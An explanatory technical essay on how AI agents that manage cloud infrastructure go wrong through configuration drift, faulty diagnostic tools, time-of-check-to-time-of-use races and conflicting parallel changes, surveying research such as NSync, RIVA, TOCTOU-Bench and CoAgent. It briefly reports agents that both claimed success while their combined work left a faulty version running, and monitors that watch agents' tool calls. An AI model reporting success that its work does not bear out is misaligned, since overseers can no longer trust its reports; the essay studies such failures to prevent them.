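Once a team decides to keep a manual change, someone has to put it into the configuration. Yang and colleagues built NSync to do this automatically. It starts from the cloud's audit logs, which list requests to change the infrastructure whether they came from Terraform, a web page or a script. This lets it find new resources that a refresh would miss.

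NSync first discards read-only requests and failed retries. A language model labels each remaining request as creating, deleting, updating, attaching or detaching something. The system then works out which changes persist, so it ignores a server that somebody created and later deleted. Finally, an AI agent edits the Terraform files, checks them against a shortened report of the remaining drift, and reviews its own edits. It can save notes on successful repairs for later use on the same project.

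The researchers tested NSync on 372 cases of artificial drift in five public Terraform projects with 47 to 1,930 resources each. They took most of the scenarios from AWS's instructions for routine maintenance. For each case, they wrote a modified configuration, deployed it from a separate workspace, and gave NSync the original files and the logs. Since they had the modified configuration, they knew what a correct repair should achieve.

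The paper's main accuracy figure, 0.97, is the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts was correct. An attempt counted as correct if `terraform plan` then proposed no changes except importing the new resources, which links them to entries in the configuration. With a single attempt, accuracy was 0.80. A general-purpose agent using the same language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 0.71 with three attempts and 0.49 with one.

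The single-attempt figure seems more relevant to a team that wants to rely on the repaired files. The researchers could identify the correct attempt by comparing it with a known answer, but a real team without one would need another way to choose among the three. Newer language models may do better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which dates from early 2025. The scoring also depends on Terraform's own comparison, so it probably can't detect an error in an attribute the provider can't read.

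The general-purpose agent read the ordinary output of `terraform plan`, which treats the configuration as correct and proposes reversing anything that differs. The agent sometimes concluded that it should apply the old configuration, which would have undone the manual change it was supposed to preserve. NSync's shortened drift report avoids much of this confusion. Without the report, accuracy over three attempts fell from 0.98 to 0.60 in tests on one project.

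NSync treats every change it finds as one to keep. It would write the forgotten remote-login port into the configuration, and a drift check would then no longer flag it. Yang and colleagues leave it to future work to decide which changes to keep. A team using such a system should therefore also run its policy checks on the repaired configuration, because the cloud's state can be unacceptable even when the files match it.

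### When the diagnostic tools are wrong

All these methods rely on tools that report the actual state, and those tools can fail too. Abuzakuk and colleagues describe a command that looks up a server's network address in a list, then tests whether the server is reachable. If the network has reassigned the addresses, the command may contact a different machine and report that the server is reachable. The answer looks normal, so an AI agent has no obvious reason to doubt it.

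The RIVA system tries to catch such errors by checking each property in more than one way. One agent decides what to verify and interprets the results, while another writes and runs the commands. The first agent may reach a conclusion only after the same property has been checked with a set number of different tools, K. For example, RIVA might read a program's logs through the cluster's management tool and then open the log files directly on the machine.

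The researchers tested RIVA on AIOpsLab, a set of cloud troubleshooting tasks from Microsoft Research, and ran each task five times. To simulate a faulty tool, they made either the log reader or the metrics reader return an empty result without an error. With K set to 2, RIVA completed 50.0% of tasks on average with a faulty tool, compared with 27.3% for a standard single agent. When all the tools worked, RIVA completed 43.8% and the single agent 28.0%.

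The results don't clearly isolate the benefit of cross-checking. RIVA did better on average with a broken tool than with working ones, which suggests that chance or a quirk of the tasks affected the scores. The single agent also improved on one type of task when the log reader failed, apparently because long logs no longer distracted it. Abuzakuk and colleagues attribute most of RIVA's advantage with working tools to the division of labour between its two agents. But with K set to 1, RIVA did only about as well as the single agent, so the second check seems to help.

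RIVA completed no tasks with K set to 3. AIOpsLab didn't offer three different ways to check the same property, so the agents kept searching until they ran out of steps. The researchers consider the benchmark too restrictive. Its tasks involve finding faults in running applications, which is related to drift detection but doesn't directly test whether a Terraform record matches the cloud. Even in its best configuration, RIVA failed about half the time, so its output alone would be a poor basis for deleting a database.

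The idea behind it can still be useful on a small scale. Before removing C, a team could query the cloud to check whether B's server exists, and separately query the database on A to check which replicas are receiving its updates. In the example, either query would show that B is gone. If B's server were running but its replication had stopped, only the database query would reveal the problem.

RIVA's design relies on two tools being unlikely to fail at the same time, and whether that's true depends on how the team chooses them. If two commands both use the wrong region setting, as in HashiCorp's example, they would both wrongly show that a running server doesn't exist.

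## What if the state changes between the check and the action?

A record can be correct when the tool computes the preview and wrong by the time the change takes effect. Suppose this time replica B is running normally and the refresh before the plan works.

| Time | Event | Healthy replicas afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2:00 pm | The planning tool reads the system and computes the preview | A, B, C |
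| 2:01 pm | The policy program tests the preview and reports no violations | A, B, C |
| 2:40 pm | B's disk fails | A, C |
| 3:00 pm | An engineer approves the plan, and the tool removes C | A |

At 2:00 C was a spare copy, but by 3:00 it was one of only two healthy copies. The agreement premise held at 2:00 but not at commit. The engineer can't see this from the plan, which still contains only the expected deletion and doesn't mention B.

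The hour between 2:00 and 3:00 is the check-use gap, the time between checking a state and acting on it. If a change during this gap makes the action harmful, programmers call the problem a time-of-check-to-time-of-use (TOCTOU) race. It is a race because the result depends on the order of events. If the disk had failed at 1:55, the refresh would have detected the failure.

### The original problem with files

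Security researchers first described this flaw in operating systems. *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) traces it to two research projects from 1976 and 1978. In the paper's standard example, a program with administrator rights writes to a file on behalf of an ordinary user. It first tests whether that user may write to the file, then opens it. If the file name is changed to refer to a different file between these two steps, the program opens that file without having tested the user's rights to it.

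Bishop and Dilger identify two conditions that must both hold for a flaw to be exploitable. The program must leave an interval between the test and the action that relies on it, and an attacker must be able to make the test's result untrue during that interval. For example, an attacker can't exploit the interval if only trusted users can alter the directories that lead to the file being tested.

In infrastructure, a hardware fault or a colleague's change can also make the assumption false, so the second condition doesn't require an attacker. A company could forbid other changes while a plan waits for approval, but B's disk could still fail.

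A program can also avoid the file race by opening the file once and using its file descriptor, the number the program receives on opening it, for both the check and the action. The operating system looks up a file name each time it is used, so the same name can lead to different files. A descriptor stays attached to the file that was opened, so the check and the action can't end up on different files.

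Server IDs offer similar protection in the cloud, but they don't help in the replica example. C's ID still refers to C at 3:00. The relevant change happened to B, which isn't in the command.

Bishop and Dilger also wrote a program that searches source code for such intervals. It found 24 possible ones in sendmail, a mail program. A person then had to judge whether an attacker could use them on a given system. The analysis revealed a previously unknown race.

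### How agents lengthen the gap

Two consecutive file operations usually run a tiny fraction of a second apart, but a language model needs much longer to decide what to do with what it has read. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts a single reasoning step at 5 to 15 seconds for web-browsing agents.

In the usual training setup, an agent receives a new observation only after it acts, so it may reason about a situation that no longer exists. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) calls this the "stale state problem" and addresses it by adding new observations to the agent's context, the text the model works from, while the agent is still reasoning. In the game Frogger, for instance, the agent can then notice an approaching collision and choose a different move. An infrastructure agent could receive health alerts in the same way while it drafts a plan, but this wouldn't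 cover changes during a later wait for approval unless the agent kept monitoring for them.

Human approval can catch mistakes that a policy program misses, but it can take minutes or a whole night, which gives the system more time to change.

A third delay occurs when an agent stops and resumes later. When it continues on Monday, its context may still contain Friday's tool output, which shows three healthy replicas. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) introduces a test for this with 40 question-answering tasks. The researchers alter a fact in a file before the agent starts, let the agent read it, and then restore the original. The agent's history still contains the altered version, and the agent has to avoid basing its answer on it.

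It's easy to underestimate how old a check's information is. *Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) measures an approval's age from the observation behind it, not from the approval itself. If an engineer approves the removal at 3:00 based on an observation made at 2:01, and sees it happen at 3:01, they might think the information is a minute old when it is an hour old.

### How likely is a change in the gap?

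A simple model gives a first estimate of the chance that a relevant change occurs between the check and the action. A change is relevant if it affects a fact that the rule or the action's result depends on. Suppose relevant changes arrive independently and at random, at an average rate of λ per hour. If we divide a gap of t hours into n short slices, each slice has a chance of about λt/n of containing a relevant change, so the chance that none does is about (1 − λt/n)ⁿ. As n grows, this approaches e^(−λt), so the chance of at least one relevant change is 1 − e^(−λt).

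The table uses a rate of one relevant change every two hours, so λ = 0.5.

| Length of the gap | Chance of at least one relevant change |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.014% |
| 10 seconds | 0.14% |
| 10 minutes | 8% |
| 1 hour | 39% |
| 12 hours | 99.8% |

For short gaps, the chance is close to λt, so halving the gap roughly halves the chance. Halving a long gap makes little difference. For example, cutting a 12-hour wait to 6 hours still leaves a 95% chance.

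The rate of relevant changes matters as much as the length of the wait. If the only relevant event is a failure of B, and B fails about once a year, the chance that it fails during a one-hour wait is about 0.011%. But small chances also accumulate over many actions. If a relevant change happens every two hours on average, an agent that performs 10,000 actions, each with a one-second gap after the check, has a 75% chance that at least one change happens during a gap.

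Many changes between the check and the action are harmless. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) describe a validated data snapshot waiting for an agent to put it into use. An audit update changes the snapshot's record but the snapshot remains fit for use, whereas a later failed validation makes it unfit. If a fraction q of changes is harmful, the rate in the formula should be qλ. With one harmful change in ten, the risk for the one-hour wait falls from 39% to about 5%.

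An experiment by Zheng and colleagues fits this reasoning. Scripted agents waited 0.3 seconds before writing to a database, while sixteen other programs altered recently created records at random times. When 90% of the competing changes were harmful, 74% of the agents' attempts encountered a change between the check and the write, and 66% of the writes were unsafe if the agents didn't check again. When half were harmful, 72% encountered a change and 38.5% were unsafe. Multiplying the share of attempts that encountered a change by the harmful share gives 67% and 36%, close to the measured rates of unsafe writes.

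### When changes don't arrive at random

In the same experiments, when competing changes came at random times, agents that checked the record again just before writing made unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts. The researchers then ran a separate test in which they placed each competing change between the second check and the write. In this test, 45.5% of the writes were unsafe, the same share as without a second check. Harmful changes also occurred in 45.5% of the test cases, so the second check had missed every one. Only a check that is part of the write itself, such as a database's conditional write, closes this gap.

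Someone who interferes deliberately can time the change to fall between the check and the action, so the random model may greatly underestimate the risk. In *File-based Race Condition Attacks on Multiprocessors Are Practical Threat*, Wei and Pu write that people had long considered file races "low risk" because an attack needed lucky timing. For example, attacks on one flaw in the text editor vi succeeded only a few percent of the time on small files. They argue that computers with several processors remove much of this uncertainty.

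Even without an attacker, the assumption fails during an outage, when several engineers and automatic recovery systems may change the same resources at once. If relevant changes arrive ten times an hour instead of once every two hours, the chance of at least one in a ten-minute gap rises from 8% to 81%. The gap may also be longer than usual because the approver is busy and the systems respond slowly. A calculation that uses the average rate and the typical wait would therefore underestimate the risk, which is most important for an agent whose job is to respond to outages.

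Regular events don't fit the model either. If an automatic job changes the system every two hours, a one-hour gap that starts at a random time has a 50% chance of including a run. But a team that knows the schedule can avoid the job.

### The DynamoDB outage of October 2025

A check that had become outdated contributed to a large outage at AWS on 19 and 20 October 2025. Many AWS services rely on DynamoDB, AWS's hosted database service. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, which translates names into network addresses.

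AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that two kinds of program managed DynamoDB's addresses. A Planner regularly produced new DNS plans, which listed the load balancers that should receive traffic and how much each should get. Three Enactors, each in a different zone, applied the plans independently so that one could continue if another failed. Before starting on a plan, an Enactor checked once that it was newer than the last one applied. It then worked through DynamoDB's endpoints, the names at which programs reach the service. In the Northern Virginia region, the following happened:

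1. One Enactor began applying a plan but met unusually long delays and had to retry several endpoints.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans.
3. A second Enactor took one of the newer plans and quickly applied it to every endpoint.
4. The second Enactor then started a clean-up process that deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
5. At the same time, the delayed Enactor reached the main regional endpoint and replaced the newer plan with its old one. Its original check was out of date by then and didn't prevent this.
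6. The clean-up process deleted the old plan, which was now in use. This immediately removed every address for the endpoint.
7. The deletion left the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply further plans, so people had to repair it by hand.

New connections to DynamoDB through this endpoint began failing at 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October. Engineers had identified the DNS problem by 12:38 am and restored the addresses by 2:25 am. Other services took much longer to recover. AWS had trouble starting new servers until the early afternoon, and the whole event lasted more than fourteen hours. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide and said it would keep them off until it had fixed the race and added protections against incorrect plans.

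The outdated check was a freshness check, which compared the ages of two plans. It didn't predict the resulting DNS record and test it against a rule such as "The endpoint must have at least one address", as an invariant check on a preview would. An invariant check might not have helped when the old plan was applied, because that plan presumably contained usable addresses and its preview would have passed. The endpoint lost its addresses only when the clean-up process deleted the plan, so the rule would have needed testing at that point.

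Each Enactor updated endpoints in transactions, so every endpoint received one consistent plan even when several Enactors were working at once. But each Enactor checked for a newer plan only once, before starting its series of updates, so a transaction could complete correctly and still write an old plan.

An estimate based on the usual gap between the check and the action would have been misleading here, because Enactors usually finish quickly. According to AWS, one Enactor can also delay another by updating the same endpoint. Competing updates can therefore both lengthen the gap and make the check outdated, so the rate of updates and the length of the gap aren't independent.

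### Tests with tool-using agents

Research on this race in AI agents is recent. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, sorted 39 papers on containing agents' actions and placed only two in the category for TOCTOU. Rashidi sees the race as one case of a wider fault, in which a system checks an authorization once and then trusts it indefinitely. Another case is a permission an agent receives for one part of a task and keeps after finishing that part.

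*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025), one of the two papers, introduces TOCTOU-Bench, which uses tasks from AgentDojo, an existing set of simulated banking, travel, office and messaging jobs for agents. Lilienthal and Hong removed tasks with fewer than two tool calls, since those leave no gap between a check and a later action, and tasks designed to test a different attack. They judged 56 of the remaining 66 tasks vulnerable because one call reads something, such as a calendar, and a later call assumes it hasn't changed.

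The researchers tested three defences, mainly with the language model GPT-4o:

- Rewriting the user's request to encourage a fresh check just before acting reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- A monitor looked for risky pairs of tool calls. It detected 25% of the vulnerable cases in AgentDojo's reference solutions, but only 14% in the agent's own plans.
- Combining two calls into one tool reduced the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds in the messaging tasks.

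With all three defences, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, a difference of only about three tasks out of 66. The 12% is also hard to reconcile with the 55 vulnerable plans, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, so the overall effect remains uncertain.

The shorter gap is a clearer improvement. Under the random model, reducing the gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 lowers the risk by a factor of about 24. The combined tool saves the time the agent would have spent interpreting the first result. This works well if the decision is simple enough to build into the tool, but less well if the agent needs to think about what it has read. It also doesn't shorten a wait for a person's approval.

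In TOCTOU-Bench, a task is vulnerable if a change could cause harm, so the figures don't measure how often such changes happen in real use.

### Browser agents on changing pages

In the other paper, Jiang and colleagues changed web pages while agents were deciding what to do. They tested ten open-source agents on nine artificial pages and five real websites. Some changes affected the layout, such as a pop-up that covered a button. Others affected the information on the page. In one case, the agent was supposed to buy a ticket only if it cost $600 or less, but the price rose from $500 to $700 after the agent had read it. In a third group of changes, something expired, such as a one-time password.

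Every agent failed the cases with changed information or expiry. Three avoided the layout errors because they selected buttons by their identity in the page's code, not by their position on the screen. This is much like using a file descriptor instead of a file name. It has the same limit, because the "buy" button keeps its identity when the price rises, just as C's ID still leads to C after B has failed.

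Many users would forgive an agent for reporting a share price that changed in the last few seconds, but one real-website case counts this as a failure. Buying a ticket for $100 over the limit is a more serious failure. The researchers also timed the artificial changes to test the gap between the check and the action, so the failure rates don't indicate how often an agent would go wrong on ordinary websites.

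Jiang and colleagues' defence is a monitor that records changes to the page while the agent is reasoning. If the record shows a relevant change just before the agent acts, the system cancels the action and alerts the user. They tested this on one of the ten agents, a sample application from OpenAI, running each of the 14 cases ten times. The agent failed every case at least once without the monitor and failed none with it. Instructing the agent to be careful about page changes made no measurable difference, presumably because it still acted on the page it had seen earlier.

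The monitor added less than 0.05 seconds to each step. Its main drawback is false alarms, since a refreshed advertisement can stop an action that would have been fine.

About 0.13 seconds passed between the final check and the action. The researchers calculated the chance that someone deliberately timing a change could land it in this gap. If the final check is equally likely to happen at any moment in a period of b − a seconds, and the gap lasts w seconds, that chance is at most w/(b − a). For a 5-second period, the limit is 0.13/5, or 2.6%. In two tests of 1,000 attempts each, changes got through 0.2% and 0.3% of the time. The protection comes partly from the unpredictable length of the agent's reasoning, so it would weaken if that length became easier to predict.

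### Approvals that expire

If a team can't make the gap very short, it can limit how long an approval remains valid. Shraga and colleagues studied this in five simulators of self-adjusting systems, including a sensor network and a job-scheduling service. They took actions that satisfied a rule when checked and retested them against the state recorded eight simulator steps later. Without an expiry rule, between 3.4% and 24.7% of the approvals had become invalid, depending on the simulator, even though nobody was interfering with the systems.

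Age alone didn't explain the differences. The researchers also measured how often the verdict on a proposed action changed from acceptable to unacceptable or the reverse. In one simulator, the rate rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight. In the sensor network, it was near 48% after one step and hardly rose after that.

The earlier formula can't produce such a flat line, because it gives the probability that anything has changed at all, which keeps rising towards 100%. But a condition that changes back and forth may have returned to its original value by the time of the action. If it switches at random at rate λ in both directions, the probability that it differs from its original value after time t is (1 − e^(−2λt))/2, which levels off at 50%. Rapid switching would fit the sensor network's results, although Shraga and colleagues caution that the curves alone are not enough to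 identify the cause.

Their expiry rule sets how long an approval lasts by dividing the distance from the limit by the recent average speed of change. For a disk that is 72% full with a limit of 80%, an approval would last four hours if usage had been changing by about 2 percentage points an hour, and half an hour at 16 points. In the simulators, this rule reduced the share of invalid approvals to between 0% and 1.8%.

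A stricter rule can always reduce that share by rejecting more actions, so the researchers also compared performance, though only in one simulator, the sensor network. The expiry rule did as well as having no expiry, while a fixed deadline for every approval did clearly worse. In the main test, the approvals came from a program that applied the rule exactly. In a separate test with four language models as approvers, between 11.5% and 36.8% of the approved actions in the sensor network were unacceptable eight steps later, but some of these may have been unacceptable when they were approved.

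The expiry rule assumes that recent changes are a good guide to the next one. But B can fail instantly, without the warning that a gradually filling disk gives. The preview without C has no margin, so under this rule the approval would never be valid. The team would have to keep C until it could check again immediately before the removal. Waiting would add only a little rent for a third replica, but in other systems doing nothing can cause harm, so Shraga and colleagues recommend that every approval come with a safe alternative for when it expires.

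## Can two changes each pass the check and together break the rule?

Two changes can each pass the check and still break the rule together, because each preview shows the system with only one of them applied. Suppose all three replicas are healthy at 2:00 pm. One AI agent proposes removing C to cut costs, and another, which is retiring old servers, proposes removing B.

| Time | First agent | Second agent | Healthy replicas afterwards |
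|---|---|---|---|
| 2:00 pm | Reads the system | Reads the system | A, B, C |
| 2:01 pm | Preview shows A and B; check passes | Preview shows A and C; check passes | A, B, C |
| 2:05 pm | Removes C | | A, B |
| 2:06 pm | | Removes B | A |

For the second agent, the removal of C happens in the check-use gap, like the disk failure in the previous section. But this time the policy program approved every change, so sending all changes through the check isn't enough to prevent a broken rule.

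In the earlier notation, with a and b for the two removals, the policy program confirmed that I(P(r, a)) and I(P(r, b)) both hold. If the predictions are right, the system ends in the state P(P(r, a), b), and nobody checked whether I holds there.

### Why a version check finds nothing

Many systems protect each record with a version token, a number or tag that changes whenever the record changes. The first agent might ask the system to remove C only if C's record is still at version 7, and the second might ask it to remove B only if B's record is still at version 4. Removing C doesn't change B's record, so both conditions are true and both removals succeed.

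A version check helps when agents change the same record. *S-Bus* (2026) describes a small test in which four agents wrote to one shared entry and the last write won. Agents silently overwrote each other's work in all 20 trials. A version check would have rejected a write based on an old version of the entry. In the replica example, however, each agent changes a different record, and the rule depends on both records.

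### Write skew in databases

*A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* (Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues, 1995) describes this problem in databases and calls it write skew. It can occur under snapshot isolation, a common way for a database to run several transactions (groups of reads and writes treated as a unit) at once. Each transaction reads a snapshot of the data from the time it started. When a transaction tries to commit, the database cancels it if another transaction has meanwhile changed any item that it also changed.

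For example, a bank may let a joint account go negative as long as the customers' combined balance doesn't. Suppose two accounts hold $50 each. One transaction withdraws $90 from the first account, and another withdraws $90 from the second. Either withdrawal alone would leave a combined balance of $10, which the rule allows, but together they leave the customers $80 in debt. The database finds no conflict because the transactions changed different accounts.

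In another example, a set of tasks must total no more than 8 hours and currently totals 7. Two transactions each add a one-hour task, and the total becomes 9. The transactions create new records, so there is no old version to compare. Two agents that each create a server under a shared quota could exceed it in the same way.

Some databases still permit write skew. *Aurora DSQL* (2026) describes an AWS database that offers only snapshot isolation. Its designers chose this partly because transactions read far more often than they write, so the database would have to cancel many more transactions if it checked for conflicting reads as well as conflicting writes.

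Peng (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, gives an example with AI agents. A team has spent 9 of its 10 daily credits, and two agents each request a transfer of 1 credit from different accounts. A policy program receives the team's current total with each request. The total is 9 both times, so the program allows both transfers, which brings the team's spending to 11.

### Which rules survive uncoordinated changes?

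In *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)*, Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014) worked out when changes can safely proceed without coordination (waiting for or communicating with each other). They call this condition invariant confluence.

Two separate sequences of changes can start from the same state, which satisfies the rule, and each keep the rule satisfied at every step. Merging their final states, S₁ and S₂, gives a state, S₁ ⊔ S₂, that includes the changes from both. The changes are invariant confluent with respect to the rule if the merged state satisfies it for every such pair of sequences.

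In the replica example, S₁ contains A and B, and S₂ contains A and C. Merging the two removals leaves only A, so removals are not invariant confluent with respect to the two-replica rule. Bailis and colleagues give a very similar example, in which two transactions remove different users from a database that must always have at least one user.

Their main theorem covers systems that must accept every change valid on the local copy and must eventually bring all copies into agreement. Such a system can keep a rule true without coordination if and only if the changes are invariant confluent.

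- Suppose the changes are invariant confluent. Each server tests each change on its own copy and accepts only those that keep the copy valid. By definition, merging valid copies then gives a valid state, so the servers never need to consult each other.
- Suppose they are not. Then there are two valid states, S₁ and S₂, whose merger breaks the rule. Cut the connection between two servers, and let one carry out the changes that lead to S₁ and the other those that lead to S₂. Neither server can tell whether the other is doing anything, so each must accept its changes. When the connection returns, the servers have to merge their copies, and the result breaks the rule.

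More accurate previews alone can't solve the replica problem. The first agent's preview is the same whether or not the second agent is about to remove B, so the agents or the systems they use have to share some information.

The next table restates some of Bailis and colleagues' results as rules for infrastructure.

| Rule | Change | Safe without coordination? |
|---|---|---|
| Every database is encrypted | Any | Yes |
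| At least a minimum number of replicas | Adding a replica | Yes |
| At least a minimum number of replicas | Removing a replica | No |
| Total spending stays below a limit | Spending | No |
| Every server has a unique ID | Choosing a particular ID | No |
| Every server has a unique ID | Taking any ID from a range reserved for that agent | Yes |
| Every reference leads to an existing object | Adding a reference to an existing object | Yes |
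| Every reference leads to an existing object | Deleting an object | No |

Merging can't break the encryption rule because the rule applies to each record separately. If the merged state contained an unencrypted database, that record would have come from S₁ or S₂, which would already have broken the rule. A minimum count or a budget depends on many records together, so S₁ and S₂ can each satisfy it while the merged state doesn't. Merging can also break a uniqueness rule, since two agents can each give a new server the ID 5 without creating a duplicate in their own copies.

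The last two rows can also conflict with each other. In an example from *Tracking State Footprints* (2026), one coding agent deletes a definition because nothing refers to it, while another sees the definition and adds a reference to it in a different file. The two edits merge without a textual conflict, but the program now refers to a definition that no longer exists.

The argument for rules about single records assumes that the merge takes each record whole from one side. Suppose a firewall entry opens the web port to the company's own addresses. One agent changes the entry to the remote login port, and another opens it to the whole internet. Each change may be acceptable alone, but if the system combines them, anyone can try to log in. A version check on the entry would detect this conflict, because both agents changed the same record.

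Coordination may be necessary for only a few rules. Bailis and colleagues analysed TPC-C, a standard database benchmark modelled on a wholesale supplier, and found that 10 of its 12 rules did not need it. The other two required consecutive order numbers. Infrastructure may need coordination more often, since many availability rules set a minimum count.

### Rechecking, combining and locking

The simplest remedy is to recompute each preview after the previous change takes effect. Once C is gone, the second agent's new preview shows only A, and the check fails. The new check and the removal have to happen as a single step, because otherwise both agents could recheck at the same moment and pass again. Recomputing wastes earlier work, including any approval a person has already given.

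A team can also test pending changes together. A preview of both removals shows only A remaining, so the policy program finds the problem before either agent acts. This requires a list of all pending changes and a way to decide which one to reject. Testing the changes in pairs isn't enough, because with four replicas in four zones, any two removals leave two copies, but three removals leave only one.

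Testing only the full combination can also miss a violation. Suppose two agents remove B and C while a third adds a new replica, D. The combined preview shows A and D and passes, but if creating D fails, only A remains. To be certain, the policy program would have to test every subset of changes that might take effect, and ten pending changes have 1,024 subsets. If the rule only sets a minimum count, the program can test just the worst case, in which every removal succeeds and every addition fails.

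Locking prevents the conflict by making agents take turns. The lock has to cover the shared condition, which is the set of replicas for the customer database, not just the replica an agent wants to remove. The first agent holds the lock from when it reads the replicas until its removal is complete. The second agent then finds only A and B left, so its check fails.

A database can get a similar effect without an explicit lock if its tables force conflicting changes to write to the same record, which is one of the remedies *Aurora DSQL* describes. For example, every removal might have to update a single record that counts the healthy replicas. The two agents would then both change that record, and a version check would detect the conflict.

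The main drawback of locking is waiting. As Bailis and colleagues point out, if each conflicting transaction takes d seconds, the system can complete at most 1/d of them per second. If each agent holds a lock for ten minutes while it reasons, at most six conflicting changes can complete per hour. A single lock for the whole system would also delay unrelated work, so it's better to lock only what a rule depends on.

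### Reserving the slack

For a numerical limit, a team can allocate the available slack in advance. The company has three healthy replicas and needs two, so its slack is one. It issues one reservation and requires an agent to hold it before removing any replica. The first agent takes the reservation and removes C. The second agent can't get a reservation, so it can't remove B. If the company later adds a healthy replica, it can issue another reservation.

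Database researchers call this method escrow. In Bailis and colleagues' example, five servers share a bank balance of $100. Each can pay out $20 without coordinating with the others, and the balance still can't become negative. *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (Balegas, Serra and colleagues, 2015) uses the idea to build a bounded counter, a shared number that stays within a limit even when copies of the database accept changes separately. The servers must still coordinate to divide or move the shares, but not for every change.

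Dividing the slack can leave some of it where it can't be used. *Token Budgets* (2026) tested three agents that each needed an allowance of 31 units to call a language model. If a budget of 60 is split equally, each agent gets 20 and none can proceed, although the undivided budget would cover a call. With 33 units each, all three completed their calls and spent only 69 of their 99 units. A shared pool avoids some of this waste if each agent reserves 31 units and returns what it doesn't use, but the agents may then have to wait for each other.

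A reservation must also stay in place when the outcome is unclear. The system in *Agent libOS* (2026) distinguishes a preliminary check, which reserves nothing, from a reservation recorded before the request goes out. If the system can't tell how much a request used, it counts the full reservation as used. Similarly, if the request to remove C times out, the company should treat the reservation as used until somebody confirms that C is still there.

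The software that divides the allowance can have faults too. *Concordat* (2026) describes a system in which an agent gives part of its budget to another agent. An early version let an agent give a negative amount, which increased its own budget.

Reservations have two further limits for the replica rule. A disk can fail without a reservation, so if a replica stops working, the company must withdraw the unused reservation. The replicas must also be interchangeable. If A and B were both in zone 1 and C in zone 2, a simple count would show one spare replica, but removing C would leave no two healthy copies in different zones.

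### Experiments with several agents

In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of coordinating two agents. They took five tasks from a simulated office and five from AIOpsLab, the cloud troubleshooting tasks on which Abuzakuk and colleagues tested RIVA, and wrote a second task designed to conflict with each. They ran each pair ten times per method with the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash. A run was correct if the result matched what the agents could have produced by working one after the other, in either order.

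In one pair, the first agent had to find and repair every program in a Kubernetes cluster that was running a faulty version. The second had to create a canary, a trial copy of one program that would later receive a little live traffic. The first agent listed the programs before the canary existed, and the second copied the faulty version before the first had repaired it. Both reported success, but the canary still ran the faulty version. The agents had changed different objects, so assigning each its own objects in advance wouldn't have helped.

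| Method | Speed compared with working in turn | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | About 1.5× | 13% of runs correct |
| Locks | 1.04× | 0.81 deadlocks per run |
| Check for conflicts and restart | 0.93× | 0.95 restarts per run; 1.83× the token cost |
| Notify the agent and let it repair its work | 1.4× | Correctness within about 5% of working in turn; 1.15× the token cost |

Locks and restarts made the results much more reliable but saved little or no time. Agents tend to read far more than they need, so they often held locks that blocked each other or had to restart because something they had only read had changed. Two agents can also deadlock, each waiting for a lock that the other holds, and the system then has to cancel one agent's work.

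The last method in the table is Lyu and colleagues' own. It notifies an agent when another agent has changed something it read, and the agent decides which parts of its work to redo. In 5 of 100 runs, an agent wrongly decided that a notice didn't affect its task. The method also lets most changes take effect immediately and guarantees a consistent result only once all the agents have finished. This was harmless for the canary, which wasn't yet receiving traffic. But the company's rule must hold after every change, and an agent that restores B later would still have left A as the only copy for a while. The system delays actions that it can't undo, such as payments, and a team could have it delay replica removals too.

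The overhead of preventing conflicts between agents depends heavily on the workload. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) measured how often agents wrote something based on information that another agent had since changed. The rates were 1%, 35% and 100% on three workloads, and the first and last workloads were designed to produce those extremes. Checking for such conflicts increased token use by about 8% on one workload and had no clear effect on the others. Locking raised token use to as much as 1.6 times the original with GPT-4o and 2.3 times with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

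Lyu and colleagues chose tasks that would conflict, so their 13% doesn't show how often uncoordinated agents fail in ordinary work. Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, looked for conflicts in real software changes. They collected 417 pairs of past changes to Django, a web framework. The changes in each pair edited at least one file in common and merged without a textual conflict. AI agents wrote new versions of each change separately. The researchers then ran the same tests on each version alone and on the two combined. Only one of 834 runs produced a new failure in the combination.

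They also built 36 tasks in which one change altered a function that the other relied on. When agents didn't know about the alteration, their changes worked alone but failed together in 105 of 108 runs. Human review may partly explain the large difference between the two results, since developers had already reviewed and merged the original Django changes and may have removed most conflicts. Xia and colleagues say that measuring the normal rate would require records of agents' parallel work from before anyone reviews or repairs it.

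When the researchers gave the agent a short, accurate description of the other change, 89 of 108 runs succeeded. The description covered a finished change, but agents working at the same time may only be able to share plans or incomplete work.

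## Why can the same change produce different results?

A preview can be wrong even if the starting record is correct and nobody else changes the system. Some requests specify only part of the result, and the cloud provider or the order of events determines the rest while the tool applies the change. The same request can therefore produce different results from the same starting state.

Suppose the company has safely removed replica C. A runs in zone 1 and B in zone 2, and both are healthy. An AI agent proposes moving B to a newer type of server, which requires replacing B. The configuration doesn't specify a zone for the new B, so the cloud provider chooses one during the apply step.

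| | Zone of A | Zone of new B | Two healthy replicas in different zones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preview | 1 | unknown | Can't tell yet |
| One possible result | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| Another possible result | 1 | 1 | No |

If the new B is placed in zone 1, a power failure there would take down both copies. Some real services choose zones this way. According to AWS's *CreateDBInstanceReadReplica*, a new read-only copy of a database is placed in a "random, system-chosen" zone unless the request names one. AWS also warns that random selection doesn't guarantee an even spread of a customer's databases across zones. If the provider chose each of three zones equally often, one replacement in three would break the company's rule.

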